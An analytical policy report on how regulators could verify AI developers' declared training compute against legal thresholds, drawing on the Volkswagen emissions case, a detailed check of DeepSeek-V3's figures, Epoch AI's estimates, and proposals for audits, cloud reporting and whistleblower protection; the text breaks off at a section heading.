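Volkswagen plainly made false declarations about its diesel emissions. In 2006 its engineers began work on a diesel engine for the US market and found they could not make one that met the limit on nitrogen oxides and still attracted enough buyers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they wrote software that recognised the standard laboratory test from its pattern of driving. The cars met the limit during the test, but on the road the software cut back the emission controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, starting with the 2009 model year.

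The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to know how Volkswagen's diesels were passing US emissions tests, which were stricter than Europe's. It worked with West Virginia University to fit portable measuring equipment to two Volkswagens and a BMW for a drive from San Diego to Seattle. The Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the legal limit by 15 to 35 times, according to Scientific American's *How a U.S. Clean Air NGO Caught Volkswagen Cheating*. The university published the results in March 2014, and Volkswagen staff then misled regulators for more than 18 months.

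In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. These add up to $20 billion, or about $34,000 per car. The ICCT puts the total cost to the company at more than $34 billion. A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees.

A large penalty deters only people who expect to face it. If getting caught costs $34,000 per car, even a one-in-ten chance of it should deter a manufacturer unless cheating is worth more than $3,400 per car. Volkswagen cheated anyway, but its managers could not have known in 2006 how large the bill would be, and they may have thought that nobody would test the cars on a road.

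The ICCT succeeded because anyone with the right equipment could take one of the cars and measure the gases that the law limited. The comparison with AI fails here because someone who uses a finished model cannot measure how much compute went into training it.

The developer's bill would probably also differ from Volkswagen's. Most of Volkswagen's came from the $14.7 billion settlement over the polluting cars already on the road and the environmental damage. Volkswagen had broken a limit on pollution itself, whereas training compute is only a proxy for danger. A false compute figure harms nobody directly, so claims for damages might be small unless the undeclared model later caused harm.

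### Why large developers may have little reason to cheat

The best-known AI companies openly train models far above 10^25 FLOP. If one of them declared less than 10^25 FLOP for its flagship model, nobody would believe it, so the company would run a high risk for a small saving.

The saving is small because these companies already do much of what the laws require. Brookings says much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies say they follow, and reports that Anthropic endorsed the law's final version because it largely matched the company's own practices. In the EU, officials promise simpler compliance and possibly lower administrative costs to companies that follow the voluntary code of practice, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

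A large developer may gain from being above the threshold. A company raising money for new data centres wants investors to believe that it trains some of the most advanced models. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors also see well-developed safety governance as a sign of long-term stability. If the company gave investors one compute figure and the regulator a much lower one, anyone who saw both could expose the discrepancy.

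This argument is convincing for flagship models, but a large company may also have cheaper models near the threshold, each with its own paperwork. The argument is much weaker for a company with a turnover of €200 million and a single model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Such a company may have no safety team yet, so it would save more by avoiding the duties, and the EU fine would deter it only if it thought it was fairly likely to be caught. Heavier duties, such as the state-appointed evaluators in California's AB 1, would increase the saving for large companies too.

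A developer can also have commercial reasons to publish the smallest compute figure it can defend, even where no law requires it to publish one. Training a strong model with little compute suggests good engineering and low costs.

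## DeepSeek-V3: checking a published compute figure from outside

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time. DeepSeek declared that training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to about $5.6 million. Many people thought this was too low. But DeepSeek had also published the model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, so outsiders could estimate the training compute by both usual methods and check whether the results agreed.

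### Active and total parameters

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on each token. Most of the parameters belong to small sub-networks called experts. In each of 58 layers, the model selects eight of 256 experts for each token. One more expert in each of these layers processes every token, as do the parts of the model that handle attention.

Anyone can check these numbers using the settings file that DeepSeek released with the model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* sets out the main multiplication. Each expert consists of three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 parameters, so the experts that the model chooses from contain 58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 parameters, or about 654 billion. The model uses one in 32 of these experts for any given token, or about 20 billion parameters. The other parameters it uses for each token, 17 billion of them,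 bring the total to about 37 billion.

The design-based formula counts only active parameters, because a parameter the model skips for a token adds no computation. For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

### The estimate from chip-hours

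DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. The H800 exchanges data with neighbouring chips more slowly than the H100, but has the same peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At full speed, 2.788 million chip-hours would come to 2.788 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The two methods therefore agree if utilisation was about 33 per cent, well within the usual range. The mistaken figure of 6.0 × 10^25 would have required the chips to run at six times their peak speed.

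The calculation is more complicated than it looks because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the H800 chip can process twice as fast. The H800 also comes in two versions with different speeds. Epoch AI assumed the slower one, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, later described the faster one.

| Peak speed assumed | Total at full speed (FLOP) | Utilisation that gives 3.3 × 10^24 |
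|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, faster version | 9.9 × 10^24 | 33% |
| 8-bit, slower version | 1.5 × 10^25 | 22% |
| 8-bit, faster version | 2.0 × 10^25 | 17% |

Since DeepSeek mixed the two formats, the true utilisation is between 17 and 33 per cent. The mix doesn't change the number of operations, but it greatly affects an estimate based only on chip-hours. The European Commission assumed 50 per cent utilisation in two of its examples. For DeepSeek-V3, that assumption gives 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP at the 16-bit peak and 9.9 × 10^24 at the 8-bit peak. The higher figure is three times the design-based estimate and just under the EU threshold.

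Zhao and colleagues also published a more exact count of 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the short formula. Attention accounts for most of the difference. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, their count comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Even this estimate depends on how operations are counted. A language model relates each token only to the ones before it, so about half of the full table of token pairs is unnecessary, but some software counts the whole table. Zhao and colleagues report 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip without the unnecessary half and 432 trillion with it, and the higher speed implies a total of about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Whether DeepSeek-V3's total is put at 3.3, 3.7 or 4.1 × 10^24 has no legal importance. But for a run 2.6 times as large, the same three methods would give 8.5 × 10^24, 9.6 × 10^24 and 1.08 × 10^25, and only the last is above 10^25.

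### What the agreement proves

The agreement shows that the published numbers are consistent with one another and that the declared chips could have done the declared work in the declared time. The later paper by Zhao and colleagues also supports this, reporting that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek declared for pre-training.

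But DeepSeek supplied all of these numbers except the parameter counts, which anyone can check. If it had declared only half its real token count and half its real chip-hours, the implied utilisation would still be 33 per cent. It could also have misstated just one of them without raising suspicion, because 2.788 million chip-hours at 20 to 60 per cent of the 16-bit peak are enough to train this model on 9 to 27 trillion tokens.

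Hiding a run above the EU threshold would have been harder, because DeepSeek would almost certainly have had to falsify both the token count and the chip-hours. With 37 billion active parameters, the model would have needed about 45 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The chips would have had to run slightly above their 16-bit peak, or at half of their 8-bit peak, to process that many tokens in the declared time. That speed is about three times what the declared figures imply.

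The two methods also cannot reveal work that DeepSeek left out of the figures used in both. About 2.66 million of the chip-hours went to pre-training, and the other 120,000 or so went to later stages of the same model. If another cluster had generated private synthetic data for the model, the EU's rules would count that compute, but neither calculation would include it.

Such an omission would have to be 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP to raise the total from 3.3 × 10^24 to 10^25. A model with 37 billion active parameters uses 74 billion operations to generate a token, so it would have to generate about 90 trillion tokens, six times the training set, to use that much compute. A dense model with 300 billion parameters would need to generate only 11 trillion. That is still a lot of text, and nothing suggests that DeepSeek generated so much, but the agreement between the two methods doesn't show whether it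 did.

### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is easier to check from outside because it is a dense model, so its active and total parameter counts are the same. According to Willison, a programmer who compared the two models when DeepSeek-V3 came out, Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in 30.84 million chip-hours. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At full 16-bit speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so the implied utilisation is 33 per cent, the same as for DeepSeek-V3.

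Llama took 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3 on about the same number of tokens. Zhao and colleagues calculate that Llama needs 2,448 billion operations per token, almost ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3. This difference explains much of DeepSeek's low figure, so DeepSeek didn't need unusually productive chips to achieve it.

The comparison cannot explain why the model was so good. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B, a smaller dense model, took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and did much worse on benchmarks. It attributes the gap to better algorithms and sees no evidence that DeepSeek under-reported its costs. If anything, Epoch AI found the run surprisingly expensive for a model with so few active parameters. It says this is because the experts are spread over many chips, which have to keep exchanging data.

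Llama is also a much easier case for a regulator, because both the short formula and a more detailed calculation put its compute far above the EU threshold.

### What DeepSeek spent

Much of the public argument was about money. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, called the widely quoted cost of $6 million wrong. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on hardware over its history, and estimated its total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that had created it, shared access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100.

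These estimates do not contradict DeepSeek's. The $5.6 million is the rental value of the chip-hours used to train one model. DeepSeek had said that this figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments", as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* acknowledges in a correction. (An ablation experiment removes one feature of a design to see how much it helped.) Patel and colleagues were estimating the cost of running a whole laboratory, and most of that cost does not count as training compute.

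A large gap between the cost of a final training run and total spending on research compute is normal. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' research compute spending with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final training runs made up 9.6 per cent of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they listed their shares.

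OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about $500 million of it on final runs. The other $4.5 billion matters for a compute threshold if some of it paid for work that should be counted. If a tenth of it had paid for private synthetic data, counting that work would nearly double the cost attributed to the released models. The number of operations would probably grow by less, because Denain and Wu expect research work to use chips less efficiently.

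A company's chip stock is also weak evidence of how much compute it used in any one training run. Patel and colleagues thought that about 20,000 of DeepSeek's chips were H800s or H100s. At 33 per cent utilisation over the same 55 days, those chips could have performed 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek may therefore have been able to train a model above the EU threshold, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 exceeded it.

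### A guess that outsiders could later check

In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which it made by training DeepSeek-V3 further in reasoning. The company did not disclose how much compute the additional training took. Patel and colleagues suspected that it withheld the figure deliberately and that the true amount would reveal a larger stock of chips.

Epoch AI estimated that the main stage of reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. It read the number of training steps and the average length of the answers off graphs in DeepSeek's paper. It had to take the number of answers per step from the company's earlier work, and warned that this assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It guessed that all of the additional training cost about $1 million.

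*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later reported that the main stage took 512 H800s about 198 hours and the next stage took them about 80. Generating data for fine-tuning took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Epoch AI had guessed more than three times as much. Its compute estimate for the main stage also exceeded 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, the most those chips could have performed in 198 hours at full 16-bit speed.

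The disclosure also casts doubt on the estimate by Erben and colleagues that post-training took about 20 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's compute. The declared hours are 5 per cent of the combined total for the two models, and the share of operations is probably smaller because chips perform fewer operations per hour during reinforcement learning. At the 5 to 20 per cent utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for such training, 147,000 chip-hours come to between 2.6 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1 to 3 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. DeepSeek reported these hours itself, as it did for DeepSeek-V3, but outsiders have less to check them against.

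The new figure caused the same confusion as the old one. Jacobs's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* compared the figure with estimates for American competitors, although the figure excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek-R1 was built.

### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed models

Many leading developers publish neither their models' parameter counts nor the number of training tokens. To estimate the compute they used, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design. If it cannot, it looks for the type and number of chips and the length of the training run. For GPT-4, it relied on second-hand reports of the chips and training time.

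Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from the cost of training. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI inferred between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided a known training cost by a cloud company's rental price.

When even these clues are missing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it uses other models, whose compute is known, to fit a curve showing how scores rise with compute. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the model's score and takes the median across benchmarks.

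Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, hiding each figure and estimating it from the model's scores. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of DeepSeek-V3, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. For the Chinese model Qwen2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24, it gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

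Errors like these are hard to avoid, because a more efficient developer needs less compute to get the same scores. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer. That rules it out for many of the models a regulator would now care about.

Epoch AI labels each estimate in its database by how uncertain it is. The ranges in Epoch AI's *Estimation* are meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The last two columns below apply these ranges to the EU threshold.

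| Label | Typical basis | Error either way | Clearly below 10^25 if the estimate is under | Clearly above 10^25 if the estimate is over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Published details, or one modest assumption such as utilisation | 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Further ambiguity, such as an unknown number format | 10 times | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Speculative | Chips and training time mostly guessed | 31 times | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

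The labels are coarse. Even under the best label, DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be on the edge of the "clearly below" range, although its published details support a much tighter estimate.

### Estimates in 2025 and 2026

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. It listed another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

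Later models have been harder to estimate from past trends. OpenAI had used about 100 times more compute for each new generation of GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI seems to have put more effort into post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI could not give exact numbers for either model. It also asked whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generates its training data. The EU guidelines count the compute used to generate the data, but not the compute used to train the larger model.

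In 2026 Epoch AI put the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A LessWrong discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* included an estimate of about 10^27 for Anthropic's Mythos and another model known as Spud. The estimate assumed 300 megawatts of electricity, enough for about 200,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, these chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. At 20 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform only about 3 × 10^26. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has remarked that outsiders overestimate the company's compute, though Mythos could be an exception to the statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26.

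Better data on chips will narrow some of these ranges. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These estimates put an upper limit on the compute a company could have used for training. Estimating the compute for one model also requires knowing how the company divided its chips, and the shares that Denain and Wu found for final runs differ by more than a factor of two across three companies.

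### Whether an estimate could settle a case

Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model, and Epoch AI estimates 2 × 10^25 with its "Confident" label, which gives a 90 per cent range of 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25. The declaration is within that range and could well be true. If the estimate were 9 × 10^25 with the same label, the declared figure would be far outside the range, and a regulator would have good grounds to demand an explanation. The estimate alone would still not prove the declaration false, because the developer might have a better algorithm or have published a misleading detail about its chips.

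Epoch AI's totals also measure something slightly different from cumulative training compute as EU law counts it. Its database records fine-tuning separately from the main figure, and its description of its method has no step for adding the compute used to generate synthetic data. An estimate that is correct by Epoch AI's definition could therefore still be below the EU's total.

Outside estimates are therefore most useful for deciding whom to question. The European Commission could sensibly have started with the 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out in 2025. The estimates are least useful against developers whose models are just above a threshold, who have the most to gain from a small understatement. Even if a developer has released its model, so that anyone can count the parameters, a regulator would still need records from the developer or the company that supplied its chips to establish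 how many tokens the model trained on and how much data other models generated for it.

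## Records, cloud reports, audits and whistleblowers

Outsiders who checked DeepSeek-V3's training compute had to rely mostly on numbers from DeepSeek. A regulator that wants a firmer answer needs records, preferably kept by someone other than the developer. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues distinguish checking the compute that a provider has declared from finding training runs that nobody has declared.

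### Checking a declared run

For a declared run, Erben and colleagues would start by comparing the provider's hardware-based and design-based estimates, and would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. This test is very loose near a threshold. A developer could declare 9 × 10^24 FLOP from its parameter count when its chips had performed 5 × 10^25, and still pass. Some tolerance is necessary because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but a factor of ten is too much.

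Electricity use could provide a third estimate. The AI Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, which a regulator could convert into chip-hours. At about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, 4,000 chips running for 70 days use about 10 gigawatt-hours. A developer that declared half the chip-hours would have to explain the other 5 gigawatt-hours.

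The study also recommends that providers send evidence with their notification, including the number and type of chips for each stage, expected utilisation, dataset size and planned duration. Much of this evidence exists well before training. Erben and colleagues put infrastructure planning three to twelve months before the run and scaling experiments two to six weeks before it. A developer that decided after the run to understate its compute would have to make its figure fit documents it had already written.

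Erben and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons would not detect fraudulent numbers that agreed with one another. To verify compute directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

### Finding an undeclared run

If nobody has declared a run, the regulator first has to find out who has enough chips for one. Cloud companies could be required to identify customers with access to more than a set amount of compute, much as banks identify customers to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also map large clusters from public announcements, mandatory reports and chip sellers' records. Erben and colleagues also mention satellite images and energy tracking, but would probably reserve intrusive monitoring for companies suspected of persistent fraud.

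One example of a public announcement is Meta's acquisition of 350,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours, so knowing that Meta has them reveals almost nothing about any one model's training compute. Knowing a developer's chip count is more useful when the developer is a start-up with a single cluster of 2,000 H100s, which would have to run for about 146 days to reach the same total.

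The study concludes that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission access to cloud companies' customer data.

### Who holds the records

| Check | Record | Who controls it | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Tokens processed, speed and utilisation for each job | The developer | A false token count or utilisation, or an omitted stage |
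| Chip-hour bills | Chips rented and for how long | The cloud company and the developer | Chip-hours missing from the declaration |
| Cloud reports | Large customers' identities, cluster sizes and time in use | The cloud company | A large run that nobody declared |
| Data-centre audits | Chips installed, power used and jobs run | The operator, which may be the developer | An undisclosed cluster, or busy chips described as idle |
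| Independent audits | A comparison of logs, bills and declarations | The auditor, with the developer's cooperation | Training labelled as research or customer service |
| Staff disclosures | Internal messages, drafts and first-hand accounts | The employee | A deliberately false figure or label |

Article 91 already allows the European Commission to ask a developer for its training logs and its copies of the bills. But the Commission's known requests concern other matters, and no request for training logs appears to have been made public.

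Cloud companies' records are harder for a developer to alter than its own. Cloud companies collect data on customers' chip use for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues consider the rental of tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks to be evidence of a large training run. But the bill gives only an upper limit on training compute. Data on traffic between the chips can help narrow the estimate.

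A developer could also divide its work among several cloud companies. Suppose it rents ten million H100 chip-hours, split equally among three of them. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 4.7 × 10^24 at each company. If cloud companies had to report only customers above 10^25 FLOP, none of the three would report this one. To detect this, the reporting threshold would have to be well below the threshold for models, and somebody would have to add up the reports.

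No general duty of this kind is in force in the EU or the United States. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to have written procedures for customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for data to support its declaration. This would help honest developers clear themselves, but it would not catch dishonest ones because they would not request the data.

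Cloud companies also have business reasons not to offend the largest AI developers. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that more than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Firms that sell it computing power also finance it and distribute its models. A cloud company's report on such a customer would not be fully independent, although a false report would still be risky for the company because it has many other customers and its own auditors.

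### Audits in state law

California has twice considered requiring independent audits and dropped the idea. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor for a yearly audit from 2026. An early version of SB 53 required audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. How much these audits improve the reliability of reported compute figures will depend on whether auditors check the developer's compute count or only whether the developer followed its safety framework.

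The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 lacks verification. Ziosi and colleagues are more favourable in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing the law. They describe its approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check the companies' claims. They want California to strengthen its system of outside evaluation and assessment, and they say the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will matter for years.

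On training compute, ARI's criticism is the stronger one, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to declare a figure that anyone could verify.

California's AB 1 would place state-chosen evaluators inside large developers, and Anthropic plans something similar voluntarily, though it could withdraw the arrangement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and says they will monitor how compute is allocated, among other things. An evaluator who works in the building for months could notice an undisclosed training run that an auditor who visits once a year might miss.

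### SB 27's monthly reports

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go further on compute than any current US law. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors. Large developers would have to publish monthly reports showing how they divide their compute among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would also cap the share used for frontier research.

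The reporting requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. A small company whose only model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would not have to report if it spent less than that, although it may have the strongest reason to under-declare.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analyzing SB 27* that independent verification of the reports would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and that the regulator would have no power to audit before then. They make these criticisms as supporters of the bill who have advised one of its sponsors.

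They also object that each developer could choose how to measure its operations. Suppose research and customer service each take half of a company's chip-hours on identical chips, with utilisation at 40 per cent for research and 10 per cent for service. Research then accounts for 80 per cent of the operations performed but only 50 per cent of the chips' peak capacity. If the bill allowed both methods, the company could switch to reporting the lower share without changing how it used its chips.

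SB 27 would produce better records but also give developers more reason to under-declare training compute. Its research cap, and its required delay before a developer can use a new model for AI research, cover only models above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies will avoid these rules by doing their research with smaller models, which would be legal. A company could also avoid them by falsely declaring 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used more than 10^25. The monthly split would not reveal this, because it does not appear to include a training total for each model.

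The proposed fines are much larger than SB 53's. They could reach $1 million per violation per day or a still-unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If a false report counted as one violation for each day it went uncorrected, the daily fines could total up to $100 million after 100 days. At that maximum, a developer that saved $10 million by under-declaring would break even if it had a 10 per cent chance of being caught.

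### A worked audit

Suppose a developer declares 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP for a dense model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 16 trillion tokens. During the year, its cloud company billed it for ten million H100 chip-hours. At full speed, the chips would have performed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the bill alone doesn't rule out a run far above the EU threshold.

The auditor first works out the utilisation. The training logs show that each chip processed about 660 tokens per second. At 600 billion operations per token, this is 4.0 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 40 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak. Each chip therefore performed about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, and the declared run took about 6.74 million chip-hours. The developer has to account for the other 3.26 million chip-hours.

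| Use, according to the developer | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| The declared training run | 6.74 million |
| Research | 1.50 million |
| Serving customers | 1.20 million |
| Idle | 0.56 million |
| Total billed | 10.00 million |

The declared figure is only 4 × 10^23 FLOP below the threshold. At the same utilisation, that much compute takes about 280,000 chip-hours, less than a tenth of the gap. The auditor therefore needs to know what the developer did with nearly all of the remaining time.

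Customer bills can be used to check the time spent serving customers. They show that an older model of the same size processed 1.44 trillion tokens. At 200 billion operations per token and 10 per cent utilisation, this takes about 800,000 chip-hours, which leaves 400,000 of the claimed 1.2 million unexplained. The chips may have been waiting for requests during those hours. If they were generating private training data at 20 per cent utilisation, this would add 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP and bring the total to 9.9 × 10^24, still just below the threshold.

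Among the research jobs, the auditor finds one of 300,000 chip-hours labelled as an architecture test. The developer liked the result and started the final training run from its parameters, so the job's compute counts under the EU guidelines. At 40 per cent utilisation, the job took 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.003 × 10^25 even without any synthetic data. At 35 per cent, the total would be 9.97 × 10^24. The auditor needs the job's own log to determine whether the total exceeds 10^25, because the main run's utilisation figure isn't a reliable enough guide to this job's.

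The label might have been accurate when the job began. To show that the declaration was deliberately false, an investigator would need evidence that someone knew the job had become part of the final model and left it out anyway.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record every workload in chip-hours, with its owner, chip type, time, code and datasets, and links to any other jobs it started. The log would also record whether the company later trained on its models' answers to customers. An auditor could use these records to trace a finished model back to the jobs that contributed to it.

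Dean and Larsen also suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. The auditor in this example could sample the research jobs in the same way. The architecture test took a fifth of the research hours, so 30 independent draws would miss it about 0.1 per cent of the time. Splitting the test into many small jobs would not lower the chance of sampling part of it, but an auditor might not recognise a small piece as part of the final model.

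This kind of audit is much less precise at a large company if it looks only at total spending. In Epoch AI's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, the seven million H100-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP cost about $14 million, or 0.14 per cent of that. Dean and Larsen believe that robust auditing could limit the error in a company's reported split to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of total compute, the error would be worth about $600 million in such a quarter, enough for more than 40 runs of 10^25 FLOP.

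Company accounts help show how a developer uses its compute overall. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute bill for half a year was $8.9 billion, with most going to research and less than a third to serving customers. An auditor could compare that split with the workload logs, but would have to trace an individual model's jobs to determine its training compute.

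A developer may also use chips that never appear in the accounts the auditor sees. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors must make sure no compute is hidden, which is a separate task from checking how the visible compute is split. In the worked example, an invoice from a second cloud company would force the auditor to revisit the whole calculation.

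### Disclosures by staff

Employees are the most likely source of evidence about intent. A log may show that the developer left a training job out of its total, but a manager's message asking for a total below 10^25 FLOP would show why. Employees may also know about a second cluster or a dataset missing from the records given to an auditor.

In the EU, the 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Erben and colleagues leave open whether this is enough for reports about general-purpose models. They would want protection for staff at cloud companies as well as at developers, since a cloud engineer might see a large training run that a customer had not declared.

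According to the California State Senate, SB 53 protects employees who reveal critical risks or violations of the act. Failing to publish the required documents for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be a violation. But the protection covers only frontier developers' employees, so it would exclude a cloud company's technician. It might also exclude a training engineer.

Employees can report a false figure only if they know what the company declared. An engineer who knows the token count may never see the company's confidential notification to the European Commission. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies know how much compute they used to train each model and could publish it immediately. Every engineer on the project could then compare the published figure with what they knew, which would make lying riskier even if no regulator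 checked it.

### Objections

Companies object that compute records reveal trade secrets. A published total gives away fairly little, since 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP could mean 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, or 200 billion parameters and eight trillion tokens. The underlying logs reveal much more, including the architecture and the data. SB 1047 would have addressed this by giving the Attorney General access to the full audit report on request and exempting the report from public-records law. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, adds that the regulator would need strong security for its information and staff. This matters because a regulator that held every leading developer's training records would be an attractive target for spies.

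The cost of audits is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. A $500,000 audit would add 2.5 per cent to the $20 million that the developer in the worked example paid for chips at $2 per hour. That would be negligible for a company that spends billions a quarter, though a full audit would cost more. A regulator could reduce the burden by asking every developer for a short declaration and auditing only a random sample and any developer whose figures looked odd.

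Auditors may also depend on the companies they check. SB 1047 would have let developers hire their own auditors, and an auditor who wrote a harsh report could have lost the next contract. Having the state choose the evaluators, as AB 1 proposes, would remove that pressure. But it wouldn't create more specialists, and they move between the few organisations that employ them. Ziosi and colleagues disclose that, of the contributors to the Carnegie report, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at California's Office of Emergency Services. Rules on where auditors can work afterwards would help, but might shrink the pool of specialists further.

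Even independent auditors can disagree when the counting rule is unclear, as two did in the French profit-sharing dispute. California's law has only one sentence on counting, so auditors could easily disagree about synthetic data too.

A developer that owns its data centres is the hardest to audit, because it has no rental bill and any cloud division it has is part of the same company. An auditor would have to rely on records from other suppliers, such as chip sellers' invoices and electricity bills. Invoices show how many chips the developer could have used, and electricity bills show roughly how heavily they were used, but neither shows which model the chips were training. To find that out, the auditor would need the developer's own job records or direct access to the machines.

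## Chips and cryptographic records that could verify a training run

When a developer owns its data centres, an auditor must rely on the developer's own job records. Researchers have proposed records that would be harder to fake. Chips could log what they do, and developers could supply mathematical proofs that training followed the declared steps. No compute threshold in force depends on either method.

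### Snapshots and training records

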